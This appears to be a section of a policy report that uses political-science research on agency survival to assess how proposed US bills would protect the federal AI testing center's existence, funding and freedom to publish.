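In *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, Lewis (2004) examined which legal features were associated with agencies lasting longer. The table shows each feature's estimated effect on an agency's chance of lasting 50 years, holding the other measured features constant. The last column shows what has happened to each protection since *Slaughter*.

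| Feature | Chance of lasting 50 years | Since *Slaughter* |
|---|---|---|
| Created by statute | 20 to 30 percentage points higher than for agencies created by executive action | Closing the agency still takes an act of Congress |
| Exempt from normal White House budget review | Close to 60%, against 20% without it | Congress can still grant it, but the president can usually fire the person who would use it |
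| Fixed terms for its leaders | About 35%, against 25% | The president can cut most such terms short |
| Limits on how many leaders come from one party | More than twice as high | The president can dismiss the other party's members |
| A commission instead of a single head | About a third as high | The president can dismiss the members of most regulatory commissions |

The result for fixed terms is statistically the weakest of these. Even under the old law, fixed terms only delayed presidential control. Lewis cites research by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast, who found that presidents took about two years on average to gain control of the National Labor Relations Board through appointments.

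In Lewis's model, a commission without fixed terms or party limits lasts about half as long as an otherwise similar agency with a single head, while one with both features lasts about two and a half times as long. The first result is surprising given how often reformers recommend commissions. Critics have long called commissions slow and inefficient, which Lewis suggests makes them easier targets. Commissions lasted longer only with the protections that *Slaughter* has now weakened, so an AI commission created today with the traditional design could have the drawbacks of a commission without much of the added durability.

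Lewis's explanation for the pattern also depends on the old law. He argues that presidents change abruptly, while the typical member of Congress changes slowly. An agency shielded from presidents therefore keeps producing policies that Congress accepts, which gives Congress less reason to close it. If presidents can now direct the commissions, the commissions' policies will change with each administration, and Congress may become less willing to keep them.

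### The dangerous early years

*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) proposes that an agency's risk of being closed starts low, rises as bad news accumulates, and falls again once the worst agencies have gone. In this account, politicians create an agency without knowing whether it will be competent or follow their wishes, and they learn mainly from occasional scandals and failures. Because closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse, they wait before doing it. An older theory held that the risk is highest just after an agency is created and falls every year as it gains supporters.

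They tested this on 398 agencies, leaving out those meant to be temporary, and found that the risk rose and then fell, as predicted. It is less clear when the risk peaks. The article's abstract gives five years after an agency starts work, its conclusion gives 12, and the fitted curves peak somewhere between the two.

Agencies were also less likely to end when the government was running large deficits, although politicians usually justify closures as a way to save money. Closing an agency costs money at first, because the government has to pay severance, move staff and win over legislators who object. A government that mainly wants to save money has little to gain from closing an AI office of a few dozen people.

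Programs seem to have a similar early weakness. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said that programs are most vulnerable in their first decade. Citing work by Berry and colleagues, he put the yearly risk of dying or changing substantially at 4% to 5%. At that rate, a third or more of programs would die or change substantially within ten years. The American and British AI testing bodies both date from November 2023, so most of their first decade is still ahead.

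The same feature can also protect an agency at one age and endanger it at another. In *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010) followed 63 bodies created in Franklin Roosevelt's first term, from 1933 to 1936. More than half were gone within 12 years, and 16 still existed in 2007. A board structure raised the risk of termination at first and lowered it only after about six and a half years. Independence from other agencies followed the same pattern, with the shift after about five and a half years. Being close to the president helped for a little over four years and hurt after that. But insulation from the executive, measured separately, also helped at first, and hurt only after about 14 years.

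The results for independence and closeness to the president give only limited support for starting an AI body inside a department and making it independent later. The result for insulation points the other way, and the bodies near the president were near a friendly one, since Roosevelt was president for their first decade and Democrats held the White House until 1953. An AI office can face a hostile president in its second year, when the same closeness may be dangerous.

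Creation by statute, which was strongly linked to survival in Lewis's work, had no clear effect among the New Deal bodies after the researchers adjusted for other features. Bodies created by statute lasted 37 years on average and the others 23, but with only 63 cases it is hard to separate the effect of the statute from that of the work the body did. Sunset clauses had no clear effect either, and some bodies outlived their official end dates.

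The New Deal record is also a reason not to assume that only one party closes agencies. Democratic presidents and Congresses ended 83% of the New Deal bodies that disappeared. Ronald Reagan, who campaigned against big government, ended none of them.

### What the counts leave out

Nearly every damaged body in the recent American record counts as a survivor under Lewis's definition. The privacy board and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau still exist. The US AI center has a new name and mission, but it is still part of NIST, so it would count too.

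The definition can also mislead in the other direction. When the government created the Drug Enforcement Administration, it dissolved four smaller narcotics agencies, which count as four terminations even though federal drug enforcement became stronger.

Carpenter and Lewis knew that a government could cut an agency's funding deeply without closing it, but they left such cases out, partly because they thought them rare and partly because deep cuts often came before formal closure. That was reasonable for data ending in 1997, but much less so after 2025, when the administration emptied or defunded several bodies while leaving their statutes in place.

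The data may also omit the bodies that most resemble AI testers. Lewis excluded advisory commissions, research institutions and offices too small to appear in the government's manual. A testing unit of a few dozen people inside a scientific agency could be excluded both as a research institution and for its size.

A harder problem is that Congress tends to insulate agencies whose work it cares about and doesn't trust presidents to carry out. Suppose farmers' groups are strong enough to win a bipartisan board for an agency in 1950 and to defeat an attempt to close it in 1970. In the statistics, the agency would count as evidence that boards help agencies survive, even though the farmers' groups secured both the board and the agency's survival.

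Lewis tried to account for this by adjusting for the type of work an agency did and for whether different parties controlled the presidency and Congress when it began. He acknowledged that a measure of each agency's outside support would have been better, but he had none. Carpenter and Lewis also lacked such a measure, which could require a separate figure for each of more than 6,500 agency-years. The gap matters because political support is the most important rival explanation for the studies' results.

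### Central banks: law and practice

Research on central banks addresses the gap between law and practice more directly. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries on provisions such as the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal and limits on lending to the government. They also measured how often each country changed its governor. If governors serve full five-year terms, the turnover rate is 0.2 a year. A much higher rate suggests politicians are replacing governors early.

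In industrial countries, stronger legal independence for central banks went with lower inflation. In developing countries it didn't, but the turnover of central bank governors was related to inflation. In Argentina, an extreme case, governors had a legal term of four years but lasted about one on average, because by custom they offered to resign when the government or the finance minister changed.

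High turnover among central bank governors doesn't always mean that politicians undermined a good governor. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and Jakob de Haan (2008) examined 137 countries and found that high inflation made a governor more likely to lose the job. Cukierman and Webb's narrower measure counts how often a governor leaves within six months of a political change. This comes closer to detecting a hostile executive, though a governor can also retire during that period.

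Low turnover can be just as misleading, because a government has no reason to replace an ally it has installed. Viktor Orbán's former economy minister served two full six-year terms as governor of Hungary's central bank, from 2013 to 2025, which looks like high independence on the turnover measure.

The US AI center had three heads between April and July 2026, turnover that would be alarming at any central bank. But measuring turnover would not have revealed the halt on publication, which involved no change of head. For a testing body, comparing the number of assessments completed with the number published would be more useful, as would checking whether the unpublished ones are mostly about particular companies or countries.

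### Reputation and allies

In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), Daniel Carpenter argued that the US Post Office and Agriculture Department gained unusual freedom from politicians in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries by building reputations for doing things no one else could. The Post Office won over farmers with rural mail delivery and moral reformers with its campaigns against lotteries and obscene material. These supporters came from different parties and regions, so a politician who attacked the Post Office couldn't dismiss them as a single faction. The Interior Department had a similar legal position but never built the same support.

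His later book *Reputation and Power* (2010) makes a related argument about the Food and Drug Administration. In the early 1960s, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Her caution made the agency famous, and Congress strengthened its powers in 1962. The FDA's commissioner has no for-cause protection and works under a health secretary, yet for decades politicians were wary of overruling its scientists.

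That reputation protected the FDA less in 2025. The health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, though it said the cuts would spare inspectors and the people who review drugs, medical devices and food. Drug companies need those reviewers and help fund their salaries through fees. The exception suggests that allies with a direct interest in the work offered better protection than general public respect, although one announcement is thin evidence.

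Patashnik made a similar point about laws in *Reforms at Risk* (2008), arguing that a reform lasts when people reorganize their lives or businesses around it. Airline deregulation survived partly because airlines rebuilt their routes and fares for a competitive market. The 1986 tax reform, which removed many special deductions, gradually came undone because few organized groups had a stake in keeping the tax code simple. Patashnik and Zelizer (2013) describe Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, as a success of this kind. It developed steady support in Congress, and its recipients came to see the benefits as their right.

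Airline deregulation also ended a well-insulated agency. The Civil Aeronautics Board had five members, fixed terms and a limit on how many members could belong to one party, and most of the airlines it regulated wanted to keep it. But by the 1970s, critics in both parties thought it kept fares high for the airlines' benefit, and Congress closed it at the end of 1984. The recommended legal structure and the industry's support did not save the Board after it had lost almost all its other support.

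Reputation and legal form can also reinforce each other. An agency with strong allies is more likely to get a good statute, and a statute that requires it to publish gives it a chance to earn more allies. Outsiders have little reason to value the testers' work if officials withhold the reports, so the halt on publication may have damaged the US AI center's future support as well as its candor.

### Who would defend an AI tester?

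National security agencies are probably the most powerful allies an AI testing body can have. A government that dislikes regulation may still want to know whether a rival country's model can attack its networks. This helps explain why the Trump administration kept the US AI center in 2025 and why reports on Chinese models continued to appear in 2026. Britain's institute had similarly shifted toward security in early 2025.

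But an office that survives because it is useful to security agencies will find it hard to spend time on anything else. If its testers discover that a popular model gives dangerous medical advice, the security agencies will have little reason to defend that work. The agencies also have good reasons for secrecy, but that secrecy can extend to findings that would not help an attacker.

Industry support has been easier to get than one might expect. In October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and nonprofits, including the largest AI developers, asked Congress to establish the US center in law by the end of the year. Congress didn't, but industry support may have made it easier for the next administration to keep the center.

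Developers have good reason to want such an office, because it can give them classified expertise they lack and because one federal test is less trouble than tests in several states. But they can get most of that benefit from an office that reports flaws only to them. Their support may therefore help preserve the office's staff and budget without protecting its freedom to publish, especially while the office needs their consent to test.

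Lewis found that an agency is at greatest risk when its opponents control both the presidency and Congress. Having sponsors in both parties should help by making that less likely. The evidence for this is indirect. Agencies created under divided government did not last measurably longer or shorter than others, but divided government is a poor proxy for who voted to create them. Agreement between the parties also tends to produce a narrow mission. Republicans and Democrats can both support testing whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon, but a study of how models answer questions about elections would soon lose one party's support.

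Boin and colleagues concluded that designers should leave an agency enough flexibility to adapt as its surroundings change. That seems sensible, but among 142 independent federal agencies, those that changed proactively were more likely to be terminated, and staying the same didn't clearly help either. An AI office that drops an unpopular subject to please a new government may lose old supporters without gaining reliable new ones.

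A public office that tests AI would do better to add allies who need its published results. Suppose a group of hospitals decides to buy only AI systems that the office has tested within the past six months, and two insurers offer lower premiums on the same condition. If a minister then stops the reports, the hospitals can't complete their purchases, the insurers can't set their prices, and developers with good results lose sales. They would all have reason to complain, and some would probably have friends in the minister's own party. Building this demand may take years, and the office would have to publish regularly before a hostile government arrives.

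## The AI oversight bills before Congress, compared clause by clause

If Lewis's figures still hold, putting the US AI center into law would roughly halve the risk that a later government closes it. On June 25, 2026, the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would do this, the AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) by California Republican Jay Obernolte, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*.

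Obernolte also worked on a larger proposal with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and they released a discussion draft on June 4 (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). In July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a stand-alone bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In the Senate, Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, have a more modest proposal.

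These bills have moved slowly. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, described a push by Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, for a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September. Politico published a draft text by Anthropic in October, and an outline exists for a SAFE AI Act. Trahan released a revision of the FRONTIER Act on November 19, so the bill may look different when Congress next takes it up.

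### Four texts side by side

The table compares the two Obernolte bills, the June draft and the Senate bill as their sponsors first released them.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Future of AI Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the office | A director whom the commerce secretary appoints | A director whom the commerce secretary appoints | An under secretary whom the commerce secretary appoints | NIST's director |
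| Fixed term or limits on dismissal | None | None | None | None |
| Money | $20 million a year authorized | $100 million a year authorized, plus fees | Fees for running a registry | None in the center's section |
| Main duties | Test American and foreign models | Test models and license auditors | License auditors, write rules, review incident reports | Assess AI systems and develop voluntary guidance |
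| Publishing the government's own tests | Optional | No duty, but must summarize audit findings | No duty, but developers must publish audits | Optional, in aggregated form |
| Yearly report to Congress | From the secretary | From the director | From the under secretary, on incidents | From NIST's director, on outside partners' work |
| Specialist staff | Up to 15 at higher pay | No cap | No hiring provision | Wider hiring authority |
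| Who can sue developers | Nobody | Federal and state attorneys general | Federal and state attorneys general | Nobody |
| State AI laws | Left in place | No state rules on model development for three years | No state rules on frontier transparency, audits or incident reports | Left in place |
| End date | Five years after enactment | Three years after enactment | None in the sponsors' summary | None in the center's section |

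Courts would probably strike down a limit on dismissing the FRONTIER Act's under secretary, who would write binding rules for companies. The director under the AI Security and Innovation Act would have a much stronger case for such protection, because the bill denies the director any regulatory or enforcement authority and has a department head make the appointment. That is about the strongest legal position left after *Slaughter*, but it would help the director only if the law included a for-cause clause.

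### The AI Security and Innovation Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) has a June 16 version and a proposed replacement from June 22, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). Both direct the commerce secretary to establish a center inside NIST within 60 days and appoint its director within three months. Neither transfers the existing center's staff, equipment or agreements with developers. A friendly secretary would presumably just rename the current center, giving it a fourth name, but a hostile one could set up a small new center and give the current testers no role in it.

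The bill's best feature is a duty to test. The director "shall" evaluate advanced models from both the United States and rival countries, so a center that tested only Chinese models would break the law. However, the bill sets no minimum number of models and no deadline, so a director who tested one American model a year could claim to have complied.

The June 16 text also leaves it to the under secretary responsible for standards and the center's director to define which systems the duty covers. The June 22 text makes them coordinate the definition with the White House science office, the director of national intelligence and the government's cybersecurity agency. These offices know things the center doesn't, but the change would also give the White House an early say in what the center has to test.

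The bill is weakest on publication. The director "may" release any evaluation but is not required to release one. The bill also forbids the center to publish any information a company has shared unless the company consents. The center's own measurements might not count as shared information, but a useful report on an unreleased American model would be hard to write without information from the company. The center can download and test a Chinese open-weight model without anyone's consent. In practice, the bill could write into law the pattern of 2026, when reports appeared on Chinese models but not on American ones.

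The substitute weakens the bill's publication rules further. The June 16 text requires the center to publish the voluntary standards and best practices it helps develop, and the June 22 substitute drops that duty. It adds that the center's publications should go through NIST's internal review, as far as the director finds this practicable. Scientific review could protect the testers' work from careless errors and perhaps from political editing, but the clause doesn't prevent the White House from conducting a second review.

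The director would have better access to the White House than to Congress. The bill entitles the director to join any formal White House process on AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The commerce secretary sends Congress a yearly report, which must cover the center's budget, its goals, gaps in its staff and any new model capabilities that affect national security. The report need not list the tests the center has completed or withheld.

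The $20 million a year is twice what Congress provided for 2026, but it is only an authorization. The 15 specialists could earn up to the vice president's salary, which would help the center compete with AI companies. Other staff would receive ordinary pay.

The bill authorizes money for six fiscal years, although the center's statute would expire after five. A commerce secretary could still keep the center open after that at their own discretion, as is the case now.

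A statute like this would protect the center's legal existence. No commerce secretary could lawfully close it for five years, and moving it out of NIST would take another act of Congress. But the bill barely protects the center's candor, where political leaders did most of their damage in 2026.

### The Great American AI Act draft

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* would have made the center much larger. The draft authorized $100 million a year for three years, and the money would not have expired. The director could also have charged fees to the biggest developers and to licensed auditors, and spent them "without further appropriation".

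A hostile executive could easily have blocked this funding. Under the draft, the director "may" collect fees, so a director who wanted a weak center could have declined to, much as Russell Vought declined to request money for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The draft also did not exempt the fees from apportionment, so the White House budget office could have withheld them, as it withheld money from the council of inspectors general.

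The draft did better on access to Congress. The director, not the secretary, would have sent the yearly report and would have had to tell Congress about any gaps in the center's legal powers. Another section would have protected people who reported violations of AI law to regulators or to a member of Congress. If an AI company fired them for reporting, a court could have ordered the company to rehire them and pay double their lost wages. This would have given Congress a source of information even if the White House silenced the center, although the section seems to cover company employees, not the center's own testers.

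The center, the auditing system and the ban on state rules would all have ended after three years. If Congress had passed the draft in March 2027, the center's statute would have expired in March 2030, about 14 months into the next presidency. A president who opposed the center could have ended it by vetoing the renewal, without persuading Congress to repeal anything.

Some critics objected to the draft from the start. A safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for advanced AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws.

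### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) assigns most of the work to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this position in a single line of its definitions. The bill authorizes no appropriation, gives the office no special hiring powers and never mentions the existing center. The new under secretary would need only the secretary's signature to take office, while Commerce's other under secretaries need a presidential nomination and Senate confirmation.

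Of the four bills, the FRONTIER Act best protects candor because it makes companies publish. Developers of the most advanced models would have to release a report with each new model, including the results of their catastrophic risk assessments. Large developers would also have to hire an outside auditor every year and post a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The very largest would need continuous assessment by an independent verification organization, which would report at least every six months. A White House official could not stop these reports by pressuring the Commerce Department. State attorneys general could request copies of many of them, and the Government Accountability Office would report to Congress each year on whether the licensed auditors were independent.

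A hostile under secretary could still keep the strictest requirement from taking effect. The largest developers don't have to hire a licensed organization until a year after the under secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. Suppose the bill becomes law on March 1, 2027. The licensing rules would be due in late August, and a court could probably order the under secretary to issue them. But if the under secretary then found fault with every application until January 2029, no developer would have to hire a licensed organization until January 2030. The yearly audits would be safer because they don't require a license and would begin in March 2028 whatever the under secretary did.

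The under secretary could also exempt companies by raising the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. An increase would have to follow the bill's criteria and could take effect only after 180 days, which would give opponents time to sue.

State attorneys general could enforce the law themselves, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for each day it continued. However, the US attorney general could halt a state's case by suing over the same violation. Suppose California sues a developer in March for hiding a failed safety test, and the Justice Department files its own case in April. California would have to wait for the federal case to end, even if the Justice Department did little for two years. California could resume if that case ended without a binding decision on the merits, but a lenient settlement might count as one. The June draft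 had the same rule.

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill's preemption clause targets closely related state laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Companies would have one set of rules instead of several. But if a president weakened the federal office, fewer independent state rules would remain, and state attorneys general would have to rely more on the federal law or on older laws, such as those against deception.

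The FRONTIER Act also drops the June draft's whistleblower section. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group ARI criticized the bill for giving whistleblowers no route to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, notes that members of the public could submit confidential incident reports. An employee could therefore warn the government about a dangerous model, but the bill would not stop the company from firing them for it.

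### The events of 2026 under each bill

The next table applies each text to four things that happened to the US AI center or around it.

| Event | AI Security and Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act | Future of AI Innovation Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce drops Collin Burns after four days | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| The White House halts publication | May expose it months later | May expose it sooner, through the director | Company audits still appear | No effect |
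| Center officials start reporting to the White House | Delays a formal move only | No effect | No effect | Keeps companies' secrets inside the center |
| The government restricts Fable 5 | Gives the director a seat in formal talks | Gives the director a seat in formal talks | May force written reasons and court review | No effect |

Under any of these bills, Commerce could have dropped Burns as it did. The AI Security and Innovation Act requires a qualified director, but Burns's qualifications were not the issue. Its three-month appointment deadline covers only the first director, so after Chris Fall resigned in July, the secretary could still have let NIST's head run the center part-time indefinitely.

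The AI Security and Innovation Act would have helped a little with publication because it names the director as the person who decides. A director who wanted to release a report in June could have cited the statute, but the secretary could have dismissed that director the same day. Congress might have learned of the halt from the next annual report, although the secretary would not have had to mention it there. That report is due 90 days after the president submits a budget, so if the budget arrived in early February, the report would have been due in early May, 11 months after the June halt.

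The June draft made the director responsible for that report, which helps if the director is willing to speak up. The FRONTIER Act would not have released any of the center's assessments, but it would have made the halt matter less. The public could have read the developers' own risk assessments and, once the audit rules took effect, an outside auditor's account of whether each developer was keeping its safety promises.

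None of the bills deals directly with testers who quietly take direction from the White House. The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) comes closest, perhaps by accident. It lets only the company and the center access the company's confidential material, so officials who answered to a White House office could not lawfully have passed that material on. But the clause protects the companies more than the testers, and it would make candid reports harder because the center could release information drawn from this material only in aggregate, with identifying details removed.

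A bill might have made the most difference in the Fable 5 decision. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would need written findings, would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding, and could go before a federal court. Congress would receive every order. According to Trahan's summary, this would be the only way for any federal official to restrict an advanced model on those grounds. Under this bill, outsiders might at least have learned the government's reasons for the ban.

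The government could have avoided the procedure by describing the ban as an ordinary export control. The bill also gives the secretary an incentive not to publish testing methods, because the secretary must prepare a technical assessment before the finding only "if the Secretary has published methods" that bear on it.

The AI Security and Innovation Act might have affected the same decision differently. When a company gives the center information about an activity, the bill bars any government from using that information to regulate the activity. This would encourage companies to share bad news. But if Anthropic had warned the center about Fable 5, the Commerce Department might not have been able to rely on the warning.

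### The sponsors' reasons

At the June committee meeting, Obernolte offered an amendment to raise the center's authorization from $20 million to $100 million a year, then withdrew it. He said it was not yet possible to know how much the center needed. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the cap of 15 experts. The committee's chairman, Texas Republican Brian Babin, favored more money but wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill", Roll Call reported.

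These are sensible reasons for leaving a number open in June, since sponsors can change it before a floor vote. They do not explain the lack of a fixed term or a duty to publish, and Roll Call's account of the meeting mentions no debate about either. The committee voted four days before the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*, so its members may have seen little point in drafting a limit on dismissal that the Court could soon undermine. They may also have wanted to let the director withhold dangerous details, but a narrow exception would allow that without making every report optional.

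The sponsors of the larger bills stressed innovation and agreement between the parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quoted Obernolte as wanting rules that keep pace with AI "without undermining American innovation". He and Trahan argued in June that AI policy can be "built to last" only if both parties write it. Lewis's findings on agency closures give that argument some support. But in 2026, Republicans who backed a bill to stop the White House from silencing testers would have been restraining a president of their own party. The search for bipartisan support may therefore have kept out protections that the center turned out to need.

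### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Any bill that the outgoing Congress has not passed by then lapses, including the one that the House Science Committee approved unanimously, and its sponsors must start again. Democratic committee chairs could quickly add a publication duty or a fixed term to a new version.

Trump could veto a stricter bill until January 2029. The unanimous vote in June shows that the center has support in both parties, but that bill left the president's control almost untouched. A stricter one would probably lose some of the Republicans needed to override a veto.

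Congress could instead use the annual spending bills, which a president is more reluctant to veto because a veto can shut down parts of the government. One sentence in the Commerce Department's appropriation could require the center to publish its finished assessments within 60 days, apart from details that would help attackers. The condition would normally last only as long as the funding, so Congress would have to renew it the next year.

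Congress could also pass the protections now but have them take effect on January 20, 2029, when the next president takes office. Trump would give up very little by signing, and neither party knows whose president the law would restrain. The center would be without the protections for the two years before then.
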